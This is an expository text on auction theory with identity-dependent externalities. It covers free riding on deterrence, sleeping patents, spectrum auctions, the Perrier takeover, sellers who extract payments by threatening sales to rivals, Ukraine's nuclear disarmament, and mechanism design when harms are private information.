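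This is free riding on deterrence. Economists already knew that people may stay out of a market when other people's purchases benefit them. The same behaviour is more surprising in a market where a purchase can only harm those who don't buy. It happens here because firm 2's purchase prevents one that would harm firm 1 more.

Jehiel and Moldovanu work out when this happens. With the numbers in the example, firms 1 and 2 would each outbid firm 3 if the patent lowered firm 3's cost from 55 to anything above 49. They suggest that this explains why some moderate improvements become sleeping patents, which the owner holds but never uses. Consumers then miss out on a lower price. The effect can occur only if firm 3 starts out less efficient than its competitors.

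A bigger improvement is worth more to firm 3 than either competitor would pay to block it, so firm 3 gets the patent. If the new cost is between about 36 and 49, the sale is inefficient among the firms because firms 1 and 2 together lose more than firm 3 gains, but neither will pay enough on its own to stop it.

Even in the moderate case, the patent sleeps only if firm 1 or firm 2 is willing to be the one that pays. Suppose neither can count on the other, and each decides at random whether to block. Blocking costs 42.2 if the other firm waits, and half that on average if both try, since a lottery decides which of them pays. Waiting costs 45.3 if the other firm also waits, and nothing if it blocks. If *q* is the probability that the other firm blocks, the two choices are equally good when

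3.1 × (1 − q) = 21.1 × q,

which gives a *q* of about 0.13. Both firms wait about 76 percent of the time, and firm 3 then gets the patent. So the prediction that firm 3 gets only large improvements holds if its competitors have settled which of them will pay, and fails badly if they haven't.

Hoppe and colleagues derive the general formula for two identical incumbents. If the incumbents have no use of their own for a licence, and δ is the harm from a newcomer's entry divided by the price of blocking it, the newcomer gets in with probability

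1 / (2δ − 1)².

If the harm is twice the price, the probability is only 11 percent, because waiting is then much riskier. With three incumbents and the same δ, it rises to 17 percent. More firms would have to hold back for the newcomer to get in, but each is more tempted to leave the job to the others, and the second effect is larger.

An entry stage doesn't solve the problem. When both incumbents are in the auction and bid at random in this way, each expects to lose 39.5 in the patent example. A firm that publicly stays out loses nothing if the other enters, because the other then has to pay to block firm 3. Both firms would rather be the one to stay out, and if both do, nobody blocks firm 3.

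### What a second licence changes

In the earlier example with two incumbents, blocking a newcomer costs 10 and its entry would cost each incumbent 15. When one licence is for sale, the formula gives a newcomer a 25 percent chance of entering. When two are for sale, each incumbent has to buy its own, so there may be no entry, and the government's revenue doubles from 10 to 20.

Hoppe and colleagues describe this as sharing the cost of deterrence, but each incumbent pays the full price of a licence. Each loses 10 for certain, which is 2.5 more than the expected loss when there was one licence and they both bid at random.

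The incumbents may fail to keep newcomers out even if both would prefer to. Suppose a second newcomer would cost each incumbent a further 6, and newcomers who expected to face each other would pay 8 for a licence. An incumbent that expects the other not to bid also expects a newcomer to get in whatever it does, and it won't pay 8 to avoid a further loss of 6. If both incumbents think this way, neither bids, two newcomers enter, and each incumbent loses 21. To avoid this, each needs to be confident that the other will buy.

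A government that wants a newcomer can reserve a licence for one. If it reserves one of two licences, one newcomer is sure to get in, and another may follow because the incumbents again free ride on one another in bidding for the remaining licence. The risk is that the reserved licence goes to a firm that would use it poorly. The British third-generation mobile auction had five licences and four incumbents, and the government reserved the largest licence for a newcomer. All four incumbents and one newcomer won licences. The Dutch government sold five licences in a market with five incumbents and reserved none, and no newcomer got in.

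The Dutch result fits the theory, but it's weak evidence that the incumbents were paying to keep others out, since their existing networks may have made a licence worth more to them. The German auction has a clearer sign of deterrence. Once only six bidders remained, each could have had a licence, and the auction could have ended with bids totalling 63 billion marks. According to Hoppe and colleagues, the incumbents kept bidding for extra capacity, which would have reduced the number of licences, and then gave up. By then the total price had risen by another 35 billion marks.

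### Making an absence believable

Staying out helps a firm only if the other bidders are sure it is absent. Jehiel and Moldovanu say that the list of participants in the final auction must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others do. If participation were secret, staying out would be the same as bidding zero. In the first example, firms 2 and 3 would have no reason to believe that firm 1 was absent, since it would gain by entering secretly and outbidding them at 11. If they bid as though it were present, firm 3 would win at about 18 and firm 1 would lose 9, which is worse than if it had entered.

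So secrecy removes the advantage of staying out in that example, but firm 1 can still free ride by bidding zero and hoping that firm 2 pays for the patent.

In many tenders, bidders must buy the prospectus and deposit a bond by a deadline set to the minute, so a firm can publicly rule itself out by missing it. If entering costs money, firms may enter at random, and Jehiel and Moldovanu's results describe what happens as the fee approaches zero. A city can stay out of the contest to host the Olympic Games by not lobbying in the early rounds. An American sports team could show that it won't bid for a quarterback by signing a different one or by spending close to the league's limit. Jehiel and Moldovanu don't know of a team that has done this for strategic reasons, and they acknowledge that an outsider would find the motive hard to establish.

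None of these methods is perfect, as they also acknowledge, and the seller has a reason to undermine them. In the first example, the seller gets 11 instead of 18 when firm 1 stays away, so it would want to extend the deadline. A seller that can commit in advance could also punish absence. In an open auction with a rising price, a bidder may not need to stay away. If leaving is visible and final, the bidder can enter and drop out at once with the same effect, much as many of the regulars did in Hu and colleagues' clock auctions.

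### BSN makes way for Nestlé

Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that BSN expected to lose the battle for Perrier to the Agnellis, so it withdrew to let Nestlé win and committed itself to staying out by selling Nestlé its minority stake in Perrier.

There is good evidence that the harm to BSN depended on who bought Perrier, and that BSN had reason to prefer Nestlé. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 22 July 1992* (1992), which reviewed the takeover under merger law, treated the resistance to the Agnellis as a reaction against a firm that might have disturbed the existing market. It calculated that Nestlé and BSN would together have more than 82 percent of French bottled water sales by value, and expected them to avoid competing with each other.

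On 30 January 1992 Nestlé agreed to sell Volvic, one of Perrier's main brands, to BSN if Nestlé won. The Christian Science Monitor's *Passion for Perrier Adds Fizz to European Merger Boom* reported that Nestlé's side made this promise to win BSN over. Jackson (1992), in *Brands must flow in water deal*, called Volvic a "consolation prize". The Commission found that Nestlé and BSN had acted jointly against the Agnelli bid. It approved the takeover on condition that Nestlé sell several other brands, and the Volvic sale went ahead as planned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nestle to Sell Bottled Water Units* (1992).

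The auction model also fits the contest poorly. There was no single seller, since the Agnellis and two allies already controlled 49.3 percent of Perrier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France Approves Offer for Perrier* (1992). More importantly, a likely loser's withdrawal is supposed to make the feared competitor less eager to buy, but the Agnellis fought on for nearly eight weeks after the Volvic agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *$2.6-Billion Nestle Bid Ends Battle for Perrier* (1992) reported that they gave up only when Nestlé and its partner raised their bid from $2.3 billion to about $2.6 billion, and that they sold Nestlé their 23.7 percent stake as part of the deal. BSN's role looks more like joining an alliance in return for Volvic than strategic non-participation.

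## Payments extracted by threatening to sell to a rival

So far, the sellers have announced that the highest bidder will win and gone ahead with whichever firms took part. In the patent example, this earns the inventor 42.2 if firm 1 or firm 2 buys the patent to block firm 3, though each would rather the other did it. An inventor who could punish a firm for not taking part would earn 90.6 without having to sell the patent.

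Jehiel and colleagues work out the most a seller can earn this way. They assume a committed seller, which can bind itself to the rules it announces even if they require actions it would later prefer not to take. As in the basic model, information is complete.

### How the threat works

The seller announces its rules and invites every buyer, and each buyer accepts or refuses without knowing what the others have decided. If all accept, the seller picks the outcome with the highest joint value, which may be to keep the asset. If buyer *j* alone refuses, the asset goes to the agent that *j* fears most.

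Refusing therefore leaves buyer *j* with its worst harm, D_j, and it will agree to any terms that leave it slightly better off than that. Suppose everyone accepts and the asset goes to agent *i*. Buyer *j* then suffers d_ij, so the seller can charge it up to D_j − d_ij even though *j* gets nothing. The seller can charge the winner up to v_i + D_i, because the winner also has a worst harm to avoid. If the seller keeps the asset, nobody suffers any harm and each buyer pays its full D_j. The seller takes a cent off each charge so that accepting is strictly better than refusing.

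Adding up these payments gives the seller's revenue, less the few cents:

sum of all D_j + max(0, highest value of [v_i − sum over j of d_ij]).

The expression in square brackets is the joint value of selling to *i*. If every sale has a negative joint value, the second term is zero and the seller earns the sum of the worst harms for not selling.

This happens in the patent example. The inventor keeps the patent and collects 45.3 from each of firms 1 and 2, the most each would lose if a rival got it. Firm 3 would lose nothing if another firm got the patent, so it pays nothing.

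| | Ordinary auction, firm 1 blocks firm 3 | Committed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | −42.2 | −45.3 |
| Firm 2 | 0 | −45.3 |
| Firm 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventor | +42.2 | +90.6 |

Most of the extra revenue comes from firm 2, which paid nothing in the auction. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out in their survey that the seller's revenue halves in an example like this one if only the winner may pay. Under that restriction, the inventor could still threaten firm 1 into paying 45.3 for the patent, 3.1 more than in the auction, but would get nothing from firm 2. When losers can be charged too, firm 2 can no longer leave the paying to firm 1, because if firm 2 refuses, the patent goes to firm 3 however much firm 1 has offered.

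In the example where three firms each value the asset at 10, the worst harms are 6, 6 and 4, which sum to 16, and the best outcome is a sale to firm 3, with a joint value of 6. The seller therefore earns 16 + 6 = 22, against about 16 or 12 in the ordinary auction. Firm 3 pays 14 for the asset, and firms 1 and 2 pay 4 each to have it go to firm 3 instead of each other. The firms lose 6, 6 and 4, just as they would in the race between firms 1 and 2. The committed seller also collects the 6 that the race would waste by giving the asset to firm 1 or 2 instead of firm 3.

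The idea of charging firms that buy nothing predates 1996. Morton Kamien, Shmuel Oren and Yair Tauman had found such a scheme for patents in *Optimal licensing of cost-reducing innovation* (1992). Jehiel and colleagues report that it is the best possible scheme for the patent holder if the firms compete in quantities and the cost reduction is modest. Jehiel and Moldovanu call it a "chutzpah" mechanism in *Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers* (2000). The buyers in the 1992 scheme are identical, so the patent holder can threaten a firm only with how many competitors will have the technology, not with which ones. When the firms differ, the seller can design a separate threat for each.

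### Why no other rules earn more

The seller cannot get more than this, because it can neither charge a buyer that refuses to take part nor force that buyer to take the asset. Buyer *j* therefore gets a payoff of at least −D_j in any equilibrium of any set of rules.

Payments cancel out, so the gains of the seller and all the buyers add up to the joint value of the outcome. This total is at most the highest joint value of any sale, or zero if no sale has a positive one. The seller's gain is the total minus the buyers' gains, so it is largest when the total is as large as possible and each buyer's gain is as small as possible, which gives the formula above. Randomising the outcome can't raise the total, because an average of joint values can't exceed the highest of them.

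The same accounting explains why a seller that cares only about money chooses the efficient outcome. Each buyer's final payoff is fixed at −D_j, what it would get by refusing, so the seller bears the full loss from any inefficiency. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe the result as a version of the Coase theorem, the proposition that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start.

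### Efficient, and bad for the buyers

In the three-firm example, the outcome is the best one available to the seller and the firms together, but every firm would be better off if the seller and its asset did not exist. Each firm loses as much as if the rival it fears most had got the asset for free. In the patent example, the inventor's threat leaves every firm's output and costs unchanged, but firms 1 and 2 pay a total of 90.6 to keep their existing positions.

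If the asset already exists, those payments are transfers and waste nothing. But an inventor who expects 90.6 for the patent will spend up to 90.6 on research that nobody will use. The inventor would earn even more from an invention that did firms 1 and 2 more damage, provided they still paid to suppress it. Jehiel and colleagues take the asset as given, so their definition of efficiency excludes this cost.

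Consumers, who would have gained from a sale to firm 3, are also left out. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that a committed seller that counts consumers' gains as its own, as a government might, will choose the outcome that is best for everybody taken together. In the patent example, it would sell to firm 3 for 42.2 and charge firms 1 and 2 nothing, because that sale is already the worst outcome for them. The seller would give up 48.4 in cash, and consumers would gain 52.3.

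### Why the buyers can't refuse together

If all the buyers refuse, the seller keeps the asset and collects no payments, which is better for every buyer than the outcome the seller intends. Why don't they agree to refuse?

When several buyers refuse, the rules have the seller give the asset to one that accepted and set the payments so that each buyer that accepted ends up one cent better off than if it had refused too. In the three-firm example, this works as follows.

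| Firms that accept | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 1 | +0.01 | −6.00 | −4.00 | +9.99 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | −5.99 | −5.99 | −4.00 | +15.98 |
| All three | −5.99 | −5.99 | −3.99 | +21.97 |

If the others keep to the agreement, firm 1 can break it and buy the asset for 9.99, a cent less than the asset is worth to it. If firm 2 expects this, it will lose 6 by refusing and 5.99 by accepting. Firm 3 likewise gains a cent by accepting if it expects the other two to accept. Accepting is a dominant strategy, meaning that each firm does better by accepting whatever it thinks the others will do. The seller has deliberately created a prisoner's dilemma. The rules have only one equilibrium, so they also remove the ordinary auction's uncertainty about who will win.

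Firms that compete year after year could surely punish one that took a one-cent bonus, but the seller can offer more than a cent and pays each buyer the bonus only once. Jehiel and colleagues conclude that any agreement to resist will break down as long as the buyers can't pay one another, for instance because they fear antitrust penalties. If they can, the result in theory is a stalemate unless one buyer values the asset very highly, because the buyers can improve on any scheme of the seller's by agreeing on payments among themselves, and the seller can design rules that tempt a buyer out of any agreement it foresees.

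### Threats that cost money to carry out

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the inventor can commit to its threat. Suppose firm 1 refuses to pay in the patent example. The inventor has announced that firm 3 will then get the patent, and firm 3 will pay 42.2 for it. But firm 2 would pay up to 45.3 to stop that sale, so carrying out the threat could cost the inventor up to 3.1. If the inventor were free to change its mind, it would take firm 2's money, and firm 1 would have kept the patent from firm 3 without paying anything. If firm 1 expects this, it refuses, and each firm is again waiting for the other to pay.

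The inventor must make its promise not to sell believable, as well as its threat. After collecting 90.6 for not selling, it could still sell the patent to firm 3 for 42.2, and firms 1 and 2 will pay nothing if they expect it to do so. In this example, the inventor can easily solve this by giving the patent to firm 1, which has no use for it and would lose more from selling it to firm 3 than firm 3 would pay. Making the threat believable is much harder, because when the time comes to carry it out, the inventor has a strong incentive to drop it.

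Jehiel and colleagues reply that ordinary auctions have the same difficulty. When nobody bids a seller's minimum price, the seller would rather accept less, and the minimum doesn't work if buyers expect this. That's true, but an auction house sells every week and can give up a sale to protect its reputation. The owner of a single patent or arsenal has no later sales in which to recover the loss from carrying out its threat. Jehiel and Moldovanu seem to have come to this view by 2000, when they called the necessary commitment power "unrealistically strong" and turned to sellers that use only a reserve price or an entry fee, the same for every buyer.

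Sellers who are less able to make credible threats earn less, and the outcome may be worse for everyone. Isabelle Brocas, in a 2003 study cited in Jehiel and Moldovanu's survey, looked at a seller with no credible threats. Some buyers then stay away, and the seller has to trade off a higher reserve price against a higher entry fee. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) studied patent licensing in which the parties can commit only through licence contracts, which set the patent's ownership, the fee and the number of licences. They found that bargaining can end inefficiently even when contracts are complete. A licence already signed with one competitor is a credible threat to another, but it also takes effect, and the industry may have been better off without it.

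### Withholding the asset

If an asset benefits those who don't get it, an ordinary seller struggles because everyone waits for someone else to buy. Suppose a company will build a hospital in only one of three towns. The host town would gain 4 and each of the others 3. In an auction, a town that expects a neighbour to win if it doesn't will pay at most 1 to host the hospital.

If the company can commit to building nowhere when any town refuses to pay, each town's worst outcome is zero, and the company can charge the host 4 and the other two towns 3 each, 10 in all. The towns end up no worse off than before the company arrived, whereas buyers threatened with a sale to a rival end up worse off. The threat is again expensive to carry out, because if a town other than the host refuses, the company gives up the 7 that the remaining two would pay.

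### Destroying the asset

In the basic model an unsold asset does no harm, which is reasonable for an inventor who owns no factory but not for a government whose own weapons frighten its neighbours. Lu (2007), in *Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design*, includes the harm that the seller causes by keeping the asset, and gives North Korea's nuclear weapons as an example. Lu also lets the seller destroy the asset at a cost instead of keeping it. Destruction may be the best outcome when the seller's possession does enough harm. The seller may also threaten to destroy the asset to extract payment from a buyer that would benefit no matter who else had it.

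Suppose a state's arsenal does 30 of harm to country A and 20 to country B for as long as the state keeps it. A third country, C, would pay 25 for the weapons, but selling them to C would raise the harm to 50 for A and 40 for B. Destroying them costs 5 and gives the highest joint value. If the state can commit to selling to C unless both A and B pay, it can charge A 50 and B 40 to destroy the weapons. If nobody believes it would sell to C, it can only threaten to keep them, and can charge at most 30 + 20 = 50 in total.

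Destruction doesn't work for every asset. If a patent's owner abandons it, anyone can use the invention, and firm 3 would be the first to do so.

Lu adds that the buyers may care how much money the seller raises. South Korea might welcome payments to North Korea that reduced its own burden of supporting the North, while the United States might not want the North Korean government to grow richer. A buyer that didn't want the seller to grow richer would be less willing to pay, even for an outcome it wanted.

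### Ukraine's missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with 176 intercontinental missiles. Jehiel and colleagues quote an estimate that maintaining a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year. They write that neither Russia nor the United States had any direct interest in these old weapons, but both feared proliferation, and several countries, particularly in the Middle East, wanted nuclear material or complete weapons. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The paper lists what Ukraine received or could expect in return.

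| Source | Form | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | First pledge under the Nunn-Lugar disarmament law | 175 |
| United States | Economic aid, 1994 | 350 |
| United States | Help with dismantling, 1994 | 350 |
| United States | Additional gift from President Clinton | 200 |
| Russia | Cancelled debts (an assumed figure) | about 900 |

The total is just under $2 billion if none of the items overlap. Ukraine was asking for $3 billion to finish the job.

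Jehiel and colleagues see a resemblance between Ukraine's case and their no-sale result. The harm from a sale would have far exceeded what the asset was worth to any buyer, so the seller sold nothing and collected payments from those who feared a sale. They describe their claim modestly, as adding "an economic element" to Ukraine's strategy. They also mention a similar case, in which China agreed not to sell its M-9 and M-11 missiles to Arab countries and the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China.

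The case partly fits the theory, since two governments that did not want to buy the weapons paid, in money or cancelled debt, for an outcome they preferred. But the theory also requires a threat to sell, and no Ukrainian government is known to have offered the weapons to a third country. Russia and the United States worried that badly guarded material would leak, and at least as much that Ukraine would become a permanent nuclear power. So Ukraine's threat was closer to that of Lu's seller, which harms others by keeping the asset, than to that of the inventor with a buyer waiting.

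It's also doubtful that Ukraine had a fully working arsenal to keep or sell. It claimed ownership of the warheads and administrative control over the forces that held them, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had skilled engineers, and a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built some of the missiles, so the country could perhaps have gained full control in time. Specialists still disagree about how long that would have taken and whether Russia would have intervened. A foreign buyer would have lacked the codes too, although the uranium and plutonium in the warheads would have been valuable to anyone who could extract them.

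Ukraine's motives don't look like those of a seller seeking the highest revenue either. In July 1990, more than a year before independence, its parliament declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and weapons under Moscow's command tied the country to Moscow. Ukraine let Russia remove all the tactical warheads by May 1992, before the large payments on the list. Later, as mistrust of Russia grew, many members of parliament wanted to keep the strategic weapons until Ukraine got security guarantees, compensation for the nuclear material and help paying to dismantle the weapons. They were bargaining over the terms of disarmament, which Ukraine had already said it would carry out, so any threat to keep the weapons was less convincing.

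The agreement that Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed in January 1994 reflects this. Ukraine would send the remaining warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations in return for the uranium. The warheads did change hands, but they went to the country that had built them. Some of what Ukraine received was payment for uranium, and some of the American money covered the cost of taking missiles apart, so neither was a payment for restraint.

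The payments also seem too small. The formula predicts that each frightened party pays the full value of the worst harm it could suffer, and it's hard to believe that the American government valued preventing a sale of nuclear weapons in the Middle East at only about $1 billion. Ukraine needed recognition and aid from both the United States and Russia, which negotiated with it together, so it could not make each a separate take-it-or-leave-it offer. Jehiel and colleagues thought some collusion between the two powers was likely. The Chinese case is a better match because the Americans did fear a sale, but only one party paid, so it can't show whether a seller can play several frightened parties off against one another.

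Ukraine's case also had a commitment problem that the model leaves out. In the model only the seller has to make promises, because the buyers pay in money. Part of Ukraine's payment was the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. None of the three promised to defend Ukraine if another broke its word. The last warheads left for Russia in June 1996, and after that Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

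## When the harms are private information

So far, every agent has known how much each agent values the asset and how much each would be harmed if another acquired it. In most sales the seller has to ask the agents for this information, and they may not answer honestly. A firm that would lose a little if a competitor got a patent would like the inventor to think it would lose a lot, if that might stop the sale. A country that wants to buy missiles knows better than its neighbours how likely it is to fire them.

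Jehiel and Moldovanu explain in their survey that what a seller can achieve depends on who knows the harms. If each agent knows how much it would suffer from each competitor's win, the externality is only allocative, and the seller can reach the efficient outcome. If only the acquirer knows how much harm it would cause, there is also an informational externality, and the seller usually cannot reach the efficient outcome.

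### When the sufferers know the harms

A seller that wants the efficient outcome can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after the three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. Each agent reports what it would gain or lose from every possible outcome. The seller chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss that its report causes the others. That loss is the most the others could have gained together if the seller had ignored the agent's report and given the agent nothing, minus what they gain together from the chosen outcome.

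Suppose a patent is worth 60 to firm 3, but firm 3's use of it would cost firms 1 and 2 45 each. The sale has a joint value of 60 − 90 = −30. In an ordinary auction firm 3 would still win, because neither competitor would pay more than 45 to stop it. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules the seller keeps the patent. If the seller had ignored firm 1's report, it would have sold to firm 3, and firms 2 and 3 would have had a joint gain of 60 − 45 = 15. Firm 1 therefore pays 15, and so does firm 2 by the same reasoning.

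Firm 1 can't gain by lying, because its report affects whether the sale goes ahead but not the price of stopping it. If it claimed a loss of 200, it would still pay 15. If it claimed a loss of less than 15, the seller would sell to firm 3, and firm 1 would lose 45 to save 15. It can't rely on firm 2 to stop the sale either, since firm 2's loss alone is too small. In the earlier patent example, either firm's loss is bigger than firm 3's gain, so neither firm's report changes the outcome, both pay nothing, and the free riding seen in the ordinary auction disappears.

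If firms 1 and 2 would lose only 20 each, the joint value is 20 and firm 3 gets the patent. It pays 40, the total harm it causes, but the money goes to the seller rather than to firms 1 and 2.

A seller interested in revenue would not choose this mechanism. In the example it collects 30, while a committed seller that already knew all the harms could collect 90. Two firms can also easily cheat the mechanism together. Even if their true losses were tiny, firms 1 and 2 could each claim a loss of more than 60. Either claim alone would stop the sale, so neither firm would pay anything.

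The seller can adjust the mechanism to account for effects on people who send no reports. Suppose consumers would gain 35 if firm 3 used the patent. A government could add this 35 to the joint value of that sale, raising it from −30 to 5. It would then charge firm 3 the 90 of harm minus the consumers' 35, so the firm would pay 55 and still gain 5. Jehiel and Moldovanu report a 1979 result by Roberts that limits such adjustments. If there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may value them in any way, honesty is always the best strategy only if the seller chooses the outcome with the highest weighted sum of reported payoffs, after adding a fixed bonus to any outcome it favours.

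### When only the acquirer knows the harm

A buyer's willingness to pay shows what the asset is worth to the buyer, but not necessarily what the purchase would do to others. Suppose a company wants to buy a chemical plant. A careful company would gain 4 from the plant and cause 1 of harm to the neighbours. A careless one would gain 6, because it would save money on filters, but cause 9 of harm. Only the company knows which type it is.

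Selling the plant is efficient only if the buyer is careful. But a careless company would accept any price a careful one would, and would tell the seller the same things, so no set of rules gives the plant to the careful company more often than to the careless one. The seller has to choose between selling to both, which is bad if careless companies are common, and selling to neither.

Jehiel and Moldovanu proved a general version of this in 2001. An agent chooses its report by comparing its own payoffs from different outcomes. When its private information consists of at least two separate facts, there will usually be situations in which it would choose the same report but different outcomes are efficient, because the others' payoffs differ. No payments can then make the agent reveal which situation it is in. So if agents' private signals are independent of each other, and at least one agent's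 signal has two or more dimensions, no mechanism reaches the efficient outcome except in special cases. If every signal is a single number, efficiency is possible under a further condition, roughly that an agent with a higher signal should be more likely to get the asset. The chemical plant fails that condition because the company that gains more from the plant is the one that shouldn't have it.

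There are some ways around this problem. The plant's neighbours could measure the pollution after the sale, and a company that had to pay for the damage would want to buy only if it was careful. Jehiel and colleagues assume that contracts imposing such payments are not feasible, which is reasonable for lost profits that nobody can trace to one cause but less so for a polluted river. The assumption that signals are independent also matters, because if competitors know something about one another, the seller can compare their reports and penalise inconsistencies.

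### Selling too little and too much

Jehiel and colleagues' 1996 paper extends the analysis of a committed seller's threats to buyers with private information. Each buyer knows its own value for the asset and the harm its ownership would cause each other buyer, which is the same for all of them. A buyer's value for nuclear weapons depends on the extra deterrence and the maintenance costs, while the harm depends on how likely it is to use the weapons or pass them on. A firm buying a patent may know both how much it must invest before it can use the new process and how far its costs will then fall. The investment affects only its own value, but the cost reduction also affects its competitors.

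Two buyers that value the asset equally but would cause different harms have the same preferences, because neither suffers the harm it causes. If the seller gave harmful buyers worse terms, they would claim to be harmless. So a buyer's chance of winning can depend on its own value but not on the harm it reports, and the seller has to treat each buyer as if it would cause the expected harm.

The seller also has to account for buyers understating their own values. If it sells to buyers with a low value, buyers with a higher value can pretend to have a low one and pay less. The seller therefore treats each buyer's own value *v* as somewhat lower than it is. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, it treats *v* as 2*v* − 1. It sells to the buyer with the highest own value if that buyer's reduced value exceeds the expected harm to all the other buyers.

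Suppose there are two buyers, and each buyer's own value and harm are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The expected harm is 1/2, so the seller sells only if

2v − 1 − 1/2 ≥ 0,

which means that *v* must be at least 3/4. Without the externality, the best reserve price would be 1/2.

If a buyer refuses to take part, the seller gives the asset to the other buyer, so refusing costs an average of 1/2. A buyer with an own value below 3/4 that takes part never wins. The other buyer wins with probability 1/4, which costs the first buyer an average of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The seller can therefore charge a buyer with no chance of winning

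1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8.

A buyer with an own value above 3/4 pays v²/2 + v/2 + 9/32 on average, which is 15/16 at the reserve price and about 1.28 for a buyer with the highest possible value. The seller's expected revenue is 107/96, or about 1.11. The seller would earn 1 by always keeping the asset and charging each buyer 1/2 for not selling it to the other, so selling adds only 11/96. The reserve price is high because a lower one would reduce what the seller can charge for not selling. At a reserve of 1/2, the other buyer would get the asset more often, so the seller could charge a buyer that never wins only 1/4.

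The seller sometimes sells too little and sometimes too much. It sells about 44 percent of the time, although 75 percent of the time at least one buyer's own value exceeds the harm it would cause. In 34 percent of cases, the seller keeps the asset when a sale would have raised the joint value. For example, a buyer with an own value of 0.7 that would do no harm does not get the asset. In 5 percent of cases, the seller sells to a buyer that does more harm than it gains, such as one with an own value of 0.8 and a harm of 0.95. In standard auction theory, a seller that restricts supply to raise the price may sell too little but never too much.

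Some of this inefficiency comes from the hidden harms, and some from the seller's interest in revenue. The table separates the two for the example.

| Seller | Average joint value |
|---|---|
| Knows all values and harms, wants efficiency | 0.283 |
| Cannot observe harms, wants efficiency | 0.208 |
| Cannot observe harms, wants revenue | 0.167 |

A seller that wanted efficiency but couldn't observe the harms would set the reserve at 1/2, the expected harm, and still lose about a quarter of the possible joint value. A seller that wanted revenue instead would reduce joint value by roughly another 0.04.

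With three or more buyers, the seller can use reports of harm only to decide who gets the asset if a buyer refuses to take part. It goes to whichever of the others has reported the greatest harm. But if the recipient gets it free, every buyer has a reason to claim to be the most dangerous. Jehiel and colleagues credit Asher Wolinsky with noticing this problem. They remove the reason to exaggerate by charging the recipient its own value plus the largest harm reported by the remaining buyers.

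### When nobody knows whom a buyer fears

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, returned to the case in which buyers know their own losses, but with a seller that wants revenue. Each buyer privately knows its value for the asset and the harm it would suffer if any given competitor won. Because buyers differ in several ways at once, the seller's problem is much harder than in a standard auction.

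Any set of rules amounts to a menu, where each item is a price and a list of probabilities, one for each agent that might get the asset. A buyer's payoff from a given item changes in a straight line as its own value or its harms change. The buyer picks the best item, so its surplus is the highest of many straight lines, which makes it convex (curving upward). The slope of this surplus function in each direction is the probability that a particular agent gets the asset. The seller can therefore use only probabilities that are the slopes of a single convex surplus function.

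This condition is restrictive. Suppose there are two buyers and the seller always sells. If a buyer's own value rises by 2 and the harm it would suffer from its competitor falls by 2, its payoff from every item on the menu rises by 2, whoever wins, so it has no reason to change its choice. The seller therefore can't treat a buyer with an own value of 10 and a harm of 2 differently from one with an own value of 8 and a harm of 4, and a one-number bid gives the seller all the information it can use.

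To get every type of buyer to take part, the seller has to satisfy only one critical type, the buyer with the lowest own value and the smallest harms, even though each type would suffer differently from refusing. This works if the seller punishes refusal by making every competitor at least as likely to get the asset as it would be if the critical type took part. Buyers with higher own values then gain more by entering, and those with greater harms lose more by staying out.

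The threat is weaker than under complete information because the seller doesn't know which competitor each buyer fears most. If a buyer may suffer no harm, the seller also can't make everyone pay for restraint, as it could in the 1996 example, because any buyer could claim that it would suffer none. Buyers in the 1996 model can't avoid paying this way because they don't know their own potential losses, so they all have the same expected loss.

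Jehiel and colleagues then consider a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. They assume that the buyers look alike before the sale, so each buyer thinks all of its competitors equally likely to win. There is one symmetric equilibrium, in which a buyer bids

v_i + average of d_ji over all competitors *j*.

A firm values the asset at 10 and would lose 6 if one competitor won it and 2 if another did. It bids 14. Under complete information, it would bid up to 16 or 12, depending on which competitor it expected to win. Because the firm is now uncertain who would win, there are no longer multiple equilibria, at least among symmetric ones.

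The asset may still go to the wrong firm. Suppose firm A values the asset at 20 and loses nothing if a competitor wins, while firms B and C each value it at 8 and would lose 9 if A won but nothing if the other did. A bids 20 and the others bid 8 + 4.5 = 12.5, so A wins. The sale to A has a joint value of 20 − 18 = 2, whereas a sale to B or C would have had a joint value of 8. B and C each include only half of the harm from A's win in their bids because they don't know that A is their most likely competitor.

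This auction, with an entry fee if buyers benefit from one another's wins, raises the most money among rules that always lead to a sale, treat all buyers alike and ask for a single bid. With two buyers, no rules that always lead to a sale raise more.

A reserve price can reduce revenue. In an example by Jehiel and colleagues, two buyers have values and harms that are all equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Expected revenue is about 0.77 with no reserve and about 0.69 with a reserve of 0.3. The reserve excludes weak bidders, which makes the remaining bidders less afraid that a competitor will win. As the seller's own interest in keeping the asset grows, the best reserve stays at zero and then jumps to at least 0.207. By contrast, Mark Armstrong found that a monopolist selling several products to consumers who don't affect one another always gains by pricing some of them out.

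### Reserve prices below the seller's own value

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2000) model a second-price auction with two buyers, in which the seller uses only a reserve price or an entry fee. Each buyer knows its own value, and the harm it suffers if the other wins may depend on both buyers' values. Without a reserve price, a buyer bids its own value plus the harm it would suffer if a competitor with the same value won, because a small change in its bid matters only when the competitor's bid is about the same.

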